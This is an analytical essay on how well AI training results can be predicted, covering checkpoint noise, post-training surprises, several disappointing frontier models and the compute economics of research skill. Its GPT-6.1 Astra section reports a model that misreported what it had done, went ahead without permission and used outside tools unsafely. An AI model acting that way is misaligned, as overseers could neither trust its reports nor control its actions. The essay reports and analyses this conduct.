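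The instruction-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint the team tested at 1.5 billion weights, so its lead there wasn't a passing fluctuation. A single checkpoint can be very misleading. The 3.7-billion-weight model temporarily dropped 28 points on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and the flagship had smaller temporary drops in reasoning and coding, which its loss didn't reflect either. A developer who compared two models at one of these points could easily have chosen the wrong one. Testing a few neighbouring checkpoints helps avoid this mistake and takes very little compute.

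### Behaviour after post-training

Behaviour after post-training is probably the hardest result to predict from small models. A scaling law requires the same recipe at every size, but developers adapt post-training to what each model can already do. In *K2-Horizon*, post-training is the stage where the recipes differ most between sizes.

Small models can also have problems that larger ones don't. After training on long tasks, the K2 models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights tended to repeat themselves endlessly. The team attributed this to the models' size and added a short extra stage to correct it, which the flagship's recipe did not include. In the 0.9-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made the outputs lose their variety, which leaves the algorithm few different attempts to compare, so the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding. Someone using these models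 as proxies for the flagship might have rejected a recipe that would have worked.

Training data can also cause surprises. The K2 Team generated 2.3 million examples of an AI agent working on software, all with the code in a folder called /workspace. Models trained on these examples looked for that folder even when the code was elsewhere. On tasks that didn't state the location, they used twice as many commands, and their success rate fell by 40%. The team later varied the folder in its examples. A forecast of the loss would not have revealed this behavior, because it improved predictions on the training examples. But a small model trained on the same examples might well have shown it if tested with the code in a different folder.

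The seed can also matter here, as it did for the form of the answers in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning runs. A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by waiting until pretraining is over and trying the post-training recipe on the large model itself. This test is slow, since post-training the K2 flagship took 13.3 days, but it doesn't require repeating the much longer pretraining run.

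## Frontier models that fell short of expectations

Several of the best-funded developers have trained flagship models that disappointed them. A sceptic can cite these models as cases where experts didn't know the outcome until they had done the run, but some of the ways a model can disappoint its developer have little to do with predicting training. Its loss may miss the forecast, or match it while the model is less useful than the developer hoped. Competitors may release something better in the meantime. The hardware or software may fail, or the finished model may behave in ways the developer won't accept.

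### GPT-4.5

OpenAI meant GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, to be about ten times smarter than GPT-4, by the team's own loose measure. In November 2024 The Information reported, citing unnamed employees, that Orion's lead over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, and that it wasn't reliably better at coding. It attributed this partly to a shortage of good new text. A month later the Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed people, reported that at least two large training runs had fallen short of researchers' hopes.

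OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By the company's own figures, it solved 36.7% of problems from a mathematics competition, up from 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 87.3%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar work at a much lower price.

In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI's researchers described a bug that caused rare memory errors during the run and produced several symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the engineers voted on the most likely cause, the actual cause got the fewest votes. The bug was in a basic function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the public software library they were using. They found and fixed it before the run ended.

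The researchers also said that GPT-4.5's loss had scaled predictably. They had been confident that a lower loss would make the model more intelligent, but couldn't say beforehand in what ways. OpenAI published neither the forecast nor the final loss, so outsiders can't check whether the two agreed. If they did, GPT-4.5 supports scaling laws but also shows that predicting a model's loss isn't enough to predict its abilities.

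Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4.5's abilities would not have prevented the disappointment. OpenAI would also have had to predict, when it planned the model, how well reasoning models would perform by the time of the release. Predicting the results of other research is a different problem from predicting the result of one training run.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training. The model had nearly two trillion weights, 288 billion of them active for any one token, and Meta claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth and then stopped testing it after poor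 internal results. Meta moved on to other models without releasing it.

The most detailed technical explanation came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. It blamed several decisions, including the use of a form of attention that divides long texts into chunks. This saves computation, but a token at the start of a chunk can't draw directly on the text before it, which makes long chains of reasoning harder. SemiAnalysis also reported that partway through the run Meta changed how the model assigns tokens to experts, and that Meta lacked good tests of how models handle long texts.

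If this account is right, much of the trouble was foreseeable. The weakness of chunked attention follows from its design, and a suitable test on a small model might have revealed it. But Meta has not confirmed the account, and it is easy to find a design decision to blame after a model has failed.

### DeepSeek R2

The Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, and many people expected its successor, R2, by May. In August the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The report said persistent technical problems kept DeepSeek from completing a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

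The chips may not explain the whole delay, because the Financial Times also mentioned slow data labelling, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was reportedly dissatisfied with the model's progress. About a week after the report, DeepSeek released a model that could either answer directly or reason first, but called it V3.1, not R2.

An infrastructure failure is weak evidence about whether anyone could have predicted what the recipe would produce on working hardware, but it does bear on how well schedules can be predicted. A small run can reveal calculation errors in a chip's software, but some problems appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks, and nobody had a long record of such runs on Ascend chips.

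### Avocado

After Llama 4, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in July 2025 that its new models would "push the frontier in the next year or so." The laboratory finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado at the end of 2025. When post-training began in January, it set a mid-March release target.

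In March 2026 The Indian Express reported, citing unnamed people, that Meta had delayed the release of its Avocado model until at least May. In internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, Avocado outperformed Meta's previous model and, according to two of these people, Google's Gemini 2.5 from March 2025. It did not do as well as Gemini 3.0 from November 2025. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's own products.

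Meta's spokesperson didn't address the test results. He said the next model would be good and would show the company's "rapid trajectory". Zuckerberg had told investors almost exactly the same thing in January. Meta had therefore publicly lowered expectations two months before the report, so its leaders may have anticipated the shortfall.

The report gives no technical cause. The comparison with Gemini suggests that timing was part of the problem, since Google released Gemini 3.0 when Avocado's pretraining was almost over. Avocado would have looked much stronger if it had come out the previous summer.

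In April Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory and presumably Avocado under its public name. If so, the delay was only a few weeks. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that by early September a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, had overtaken all of Google's models on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

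### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4

By then Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was also delayed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said in May 2026 that it would come out in June. In mid-July Juby Babu of Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report, based on conversations with ten current and former employees, that the model was months behind schedule and particularly weak at coding. According to the report, Google updated the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, but the results fell short of expectations.

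The report came only a few weeks after the new data. Pretraining a flagship model takes much longer, so Google presumably used the data in a later, shorter stage of training. Its engineers evidently hoped for a larger gain, which fits the difficulty of predicting how data will affect an ability. But nobody has reported how large a gain they expected or whether they first tried the data on smaller models.

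A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models", but neither confirmed nor denied the coding problems.

Shao also cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Google discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough over Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, so a candidate that would have been a clear advance in May could have seemed hardly worth releasing by August.

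People who spoke to the Journal also said Flash takes less computing capacity to modify than Pro, so several teams can try different approaches at the same time. The constraint on Pro resembles the compute limit the sceptic describes. If every improvement to Flash had carried over predictably, Google could have experimented on Flash and applied the best changes to Pro once. The discarded candidates suggest that this didn't fully work. They could also mean that the improvements carried over well and left Pro only slightly ahead, as before.

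Other explanations concern the organisation. According to Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026), Bloomberg found that many teams were building coding tools separately, that several layers of people had a say in each release, and that employees competed for computing power. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, half a dozen current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described poor morale. One who had worked on training said Google had neglected agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task by itself, while defending its search business against ChatGPT.

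Google disputes that morale has harmed its models, and says that fewer of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But if Google did neglect agentic coding, its model's weakness at coding was easy to predict.

At the end of September, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company would not release 3.5 Pro (Reuters, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). On the same day, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model than those in its Pro line. Google opened it to developers and consumers two weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, it matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at 60% of the cost per task, based on introductory prices.

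Google released Argon less than three months after the first reports of trouble with 3.5 Pro, so it was probably already working on Argon during those problems. Engadget concludes that Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4. If so, 3.5 Pro may have been good enough to finish but not worth the people and compute once a better model was on the way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2026 published in Mint. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but decided not to after internal tests.

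Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often by going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off for OpenAI, which wants a model to stay within the limits of its task but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up, which may be part of why it overstepped. Before training began, a researcher could have identified the risk that a model that learns to get past obstacles might treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, but predicting how often it would do so is much harder.

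NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That sounds like a near miss, and a release decision is all-or-nothing, like marking a test answer right or wrong, so OpenAI could have forecast the rate of bad behaviour quite accurately and still been wrong about whether the model would pass.

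OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the decision. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Fifty days is too short to pretrain a new model of this size, post-train it and test it, so OpenAI must have either started from an existing pretrained model or already had another one well under way. If it reused the pretrained model behind GPT-6.1, then only post-training, the last and shortest stage of GPT-6.1's training, went wrong.

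### Whose forecasts failed?

The table sorts the six cases by kind of failure. GPT-4.5 appears twice, because its bug and its reception were separate problems.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Loss missed its forecast | None reported | |
| Loss as forecast, model less useful than hoped | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI on the loss, unnamed employees on the usefulness |
| Other models moved ahead | Avocado, Gemini 3.5 Pro | Unnamed sources |
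| Infrastructure failed | R2, and for a time GPT-4.5 | Unnamed sources for R2, OpenAI for GPT-4.5 |
| Unacceptable behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's head of safety systems |
| Weak results, cause disputed | Behemoth | Unnamed sources and an outside firm |

The empty first row is weak evidence for scaling laws, because developers rarely publish their loss forecasts and a journalist's source is more likely to mention poor coding than a loss 0.02 above the forecast. Behemoth, Avocado or Gemini 3.5 Pro could have missed a loss forecast without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

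The expectations these models missed were mostly release dates, public promises or hopes. Zuckerberg's remark about the frontier was partly meant to reassure investors, and a target date helps a team organise its work. Neither is the run designers' estimate of the most likely result. An engineer may well have expected Avocado to end up about where it did.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of the six that an expert team failed to foresee a result. A named official described what went wrong, the comparison was with the company's own earlier model, and OpenAI probably would not have planned an October release if it had expected the model to fail its tests. But the sceptic needs to show that the team could not have foreseen the result, and this evidence shows only that it did not. The evidence is also about the model's behaviour, so it would support no conclusion about the loss.

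Gemini 3.5 Pro is also some evidence for the sceptic's view. Google's researchers apparently had to build and test several candidates to learn that none was good enough, even though they had a lot of experience with very similar models. Without knowing what the researchers predicted for each candidate, outsiders can't tell whether the results surprised them or whether they were trying candidates they thought were unlikely to succeed.

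### Why failures are easier to find

There is often less evidence about a case than the number of articles suggests. Babu and Android Authority relay the same Bloomberg report about Gemini, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain. Accounts of the same decision can also differ in important details. The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, while the Associated Press, in the article that NPR carried, wrote that OpenAI was delaying it.

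Unnamed sources may know a great deal, but each sees only part of a large project. Someone who left over a dispute may remember the disagreements better than the experiments. Companies, by contrast, have an incentive to present a weak model as a deliberate choice or a step toward a better one.

Journalists also have little reason to investigate a run that went to plan. Suppose each forecast has a 90% chance of being roughly right, and six developers each carry out five major runs. On average, three of the 30 forecasts will fail, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 96%. We should therefore expect to see some famous disappointments even if forecasting usually works. To estimate how often it fails, someone would need to count all 30 runs.

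The same companies had strong releases in 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk. Google, OpenAI and Meta released Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, respectively, within months of their disappointments. These successes don't show that the developers predicted them, because a model can also turn out better than its developers expected. An unexpectedly good model supports the sceptic's argument as much as an unexpectedly bad one, although people rarely call it a failed forecast.

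### A record that would settle it

To judge whether a result was foreseeable, an outsider would need the developer's forecast from before the run, with error ranges, for the loss and for particular abilities and behaviours. They would also need the results of the small runs available at the time and a log of every later change to the data, settings and software. Without the log, they couldn't tell a bad forecast from a good forecast of a recipe that the developer then changed. They would need these records for the developer's successful runs as well as its failed ones.

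Such a record could show that a forecast was wrong, but it is harder to show that nobody could have made a better one. One test would be to give the same early evidence to several independent teams and ask each for a forecast. If some of them were consistently right, the developer had missed something. If none of them did better than a simple guess based on earlier models, probably nobody could have predicted the result from that evidence, though a better theory might make it possible.

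For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful experiment would be to repeat the post-training, say ten times, from the same pretrained model, changing only the seed. If all ten models were more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, the recipe was the cause, and a smaller model trained the same way might have shown the same problem beforehand. If only four were, OpenAI was partly unlucky, and the best possible forecast would have been a 40% chance of a more deceptive model. At the pace of the K2 flagship's post-training, ten repeats would take more than four months. A quicker first step would be to check whether smaller models that went through similar post-training had already become more deceptive.

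## How many experiments a better researcher still needs

Better researchers might have rejected some of Google's candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro without building them. The compute saved would depend on how much the skipped experiments would have used.

Suppose a developer has m ideas for improving a model. She tests each idea in a small run that costs a fraction f of a full-scale run, and then confirms the best ones with k full-scale runs. Her total cost, counted in full-scale runs, is

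mf + k

In an invented example, k is 1 and a researcher has 200 ideas. A colleague with better judgement can rule out 180 of them without testing, so he tests only the other 20.

| Cost of a small run (f) | Total with 200 ideas | Total with 20 ideas | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 15% |
| 1/50 | 5 | 1.4 | 72% |

The colleague skips 90% of the small runs in both cases, but this saves little if small runs use very little compute. He still needs the last full-scale run, because it produces the model to be released.

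Skill can also reduce f. If the developer still tests all 200 ideas but learns to get the same answers from runs a twentieth of the size, the total compute she needs falls from 5 to 1.2. That is a 76% reduction, slightly more than her colleague achieved through judgement.

Real research budgets look more like the expensive case. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. If experiments use nine times as much compute as the final run and all of them are small tests, cutting m to a tenth saves 81% of the total compute. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that the make-up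 of this experimental compute is unclear. Some of it may have gone to a few large runs, which count towards k.

A better researcher could skip some of the ideas that fail. The Decoder reports that METR, which measures AI abilities, interviewed two contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took very roughly 16 hours of human work, and the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

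### What skill can do about each obstacle

Noise multiplies the compute needed to screen ideas. If each idea needs n repeats, the total compute for the small runs is nmf, and n grows quickly as the differences to be detected shrink. A good researcher can't eliminate the variation between seeds, but can choose a less noisy measure, such as the loss on the correct answers instead of the benchmark score, and save the repeats for close decisions.

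Skill helps most with known instabilities. A researcher who knows that attention logits can grow too large can check for this by training a small model at a high learning rate. One check covers a whole training recipe, so the compute needed for it doesn't grow with the number of ideas.

Effects that change with scale take more compute to study, because no single small run reveals them. She needs runs at several sizes, and the largest size uses most of the compute. She can reduce the total by testing in stages. Testing 200 ideas at 1/1000 of full-scale compute, the best 20 again at 1/50, and the winner at full scale takes as much compute as 1.6 full-scale runs. Testing all 200 at 1/50 and then the winner at full scale would take 5. But testing in stages may drop an idea that only works in large models, as may have happened if the K2 Team's predicted reversal between data mixtures was wrong.

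Thinking harder before a run won't help a developer foresee a hardware fault or a kind of failure nobody has seen before. But monitoring and checkpoints let them rescue the run instead of repeating it, which keeps k from rising.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists approach the question using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and more thinking speeds up research only up to a point.

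A common formula for combining the inputs shows where that point lies:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is the amount of thinking, each as a multiple of today's level. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

| σ | ρ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
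|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Epoch AI has argued that limited compute could stop a runaway acceleration of AI research early. Its example of how strongly inputs can depend on each other was American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is 0.7. That value implies a limit of about six times today's speed. In Forethought's reply, Tom Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which would put the limit at 32 times or more. The values of σ behind the limits of six and 32 are only about 0.12 apart, so an estimate would have to be very precise to settle the dispute.

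The available estimates are much less precise than that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. If the raw amount of compute is what matters, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

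But flagship models also grew, so an experiment near flagship size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-flagship experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without also running more of these large experiments.

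Both estimates assume that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. You's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two sources may define research differently. The first estimate also fell from above 1 to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices.

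Whitfill and Wu's model has a factor x for how well researchers extrapolate from small experiments, which corresponds to 1/f in the cost model. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant x doesn't affect σ, but better researchers might raise x. It also depends on what researchers want to know. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that were much smaller, relative to the full-size run, than those Magnusson and colleagues needed to rank datasets by average benchmark score.

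Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research than in manufacturing. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early, whereas a washing-machine manufacturer can't learn much from building a tiny washing machine. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The manufacturing estimates describe the effect of adding workers, usually over about a twofold range. Davidson thinks smarter workers would be less constrained by equipment than extra workers would be.

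Davidson responds to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. He says the world's capacity to run them has shrunk over the past ten years, because flagship runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it didn't. This is a good argument against an absolute limit but a weaker one against a partial limit, because developers also hired many more researchers over those years, which could have hidden some of the slowdown.

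Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as its best one, instead of its median one. According to Forethought, the median guess was six times faster. This skill is often called research taste, and it is an important input to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Eight guesses are weak evidence for such a large effect, though later experiments have measured something similar more directly.

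Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the substitution estimates inconclusive. They propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI systems as the labour to save money. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of better AI on research without first working out σ. They roughly calculate that AI progress would speed up without extra people or compute if each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point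 has been rising.

### Predicting results before the run

A researcher can skip an experiment only if she can predict its result well enough. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this kind of prediction with pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a language model's safeguards. A forecaster had to predict which idea did better on most of a set of benchmarks, so guessing would be right half the time.

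Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Using the best forecaster for each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised accuracy to only 60.0%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without fine-tuning, it did no better than chance.

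The comparison with the experts is weak because it covers only 45 pairs. The 64.4% score means 29 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 77%. The experts also spent nine minutes on each pair, while a researcher planning her own experiment knows far more about it. The result on the full set is much more certain, but it concerns published comparisons, and papers rarely report ideas that failed. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

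Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, avoided this problem by running the experiments themselves. They collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, mostly from changes to the training of models with 100 to 190 million weights. Claude Opus 5 then predicted how much each new change would help. In five of the settings, the researchers could also give it earlier results from the same setting. Adding those results raised the average correlation between its predicted ranking and the real one from 0.51 to 0.77. If the gains roughly follow a bell curve, it would put about 68% of pairs of changes in the right order without the earlier results and 79% with them.

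They also had the model choose three of 16 candidates to run. The table shows how much of the best candidate's gain each method missed on average, for a language model with 100 million weights. The gain is measured in bits per byte, a form of the loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

| Method of choosing | Gain missed (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0132 |
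| Claude Opus 5, no past results | 0.0028 |
| Average of the most similar past experiments | 0.0018 |
| Claude Opus 5 with past results | 0.0007 |

Running three candidates instead of 16 cuts m by 81%, and it kept almost all of the gain when past results were available. But a simple average of similar experiments beat the language model when only the average could use past results. In another setting, where the goal was to make a model run faster, the average did better even when the language model had the same information.

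Past results from other settings also helped, though they could mislead a simple method. Averaging similar experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5 predicted, without seeing any past results, that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035, so it evidently had useful information about how the change would interact with the recipe.

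Past results helped Claude Opus 5 much more than extra reasoning did. When Wang and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. With past results, it was 0.89 at the lowest effort. Those results came from 320 experiments that had to be run first. At a saving of 13 runs in every 16, the runs saved would match that number after about 400 further candidates. A large developer already has such records, so it would save runs from the start.

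### How far skill stretches compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the effect of skill on compute more directly. It set eight research problems, such as choosing pretraining data, and gave each researcher 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia GPU. The researchers, who were either people or AI models, only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming ability didn't affect the comparison. The human standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 experts.

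The experts needed about 7% of the compute that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, took to reach the same score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The measure counts the weaker researcher's full 40 hours even if progress stopped earlier, which can exaggerate these gaps. Still, the gaps suggest that researchers of different skill need very different amounts of experimentation to make the same progress.

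Extra thinking also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance which results would make it abandon a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and it cost 53% more. However, the interval for the efficiency factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

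The best human researchers still handled noise better. They measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs together, so it seldom stopped testing an unpromising idea partway through.

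Jaffe and Sherburn then asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores. Predicting no change from the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that even someone who knew every experiment's true average score would have an error of at least 0.211. Recent models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, so their error is roughly 0.41.

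A forecast with an error above 0.211 can still be as useful as an experiment, because a single run is noisy too. If the noise follows a bell curve, using one run to predict the next gives an error √2 times as large as using the true average, or about 0.30. A model with that error would predict the next score as well as a real run does, using almost no compute. Current models have larger errors, even with at least two earlier results from each attempt.

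### Is there a floor?

Computational irreducibility doesn't set a minimum number of experiments, because a researcher can choose between two recipes without knowing the exact weights either would produce. Researchers need experiments mainly because they lack facts about new data and methods. The results of Wang and colleagues show that one experiment can supply facts that make later ones unnecessary. Some experiments are still needed, because nobody can deduce a new dataset's scaling law from old ones with certainty. The minimum number depends on what researchers already know and will change as they learn.

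Present practice is probably well above this minimum for small experiments. If researchers were close to it, the best would need about as much compute as the good ones, but Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences. However, their problems were unusually favourable because scoring was quick and reliable. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, so the results provide little evidence about how many experiments a new idea needs.

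For frontier models, the compute saved by better judgement depends on how much of the experimental compute goes to large runs that smaller ones can't replace. Suppose a developer uses as much compute as ten full-scale runs, with one going to the final run and nine to small tests. If better judgement cuts the tests to a tenth, it saves 81% of the total, as before. If the developer also needs five large trial runs, only four runs' worth of compute goes to small tests, and the same improvement saves 36%. Saving more would require replacing some of the large trials with forecasts. Researchers can already forecast the loss fairly well, but they forecast abilities much less reliably.
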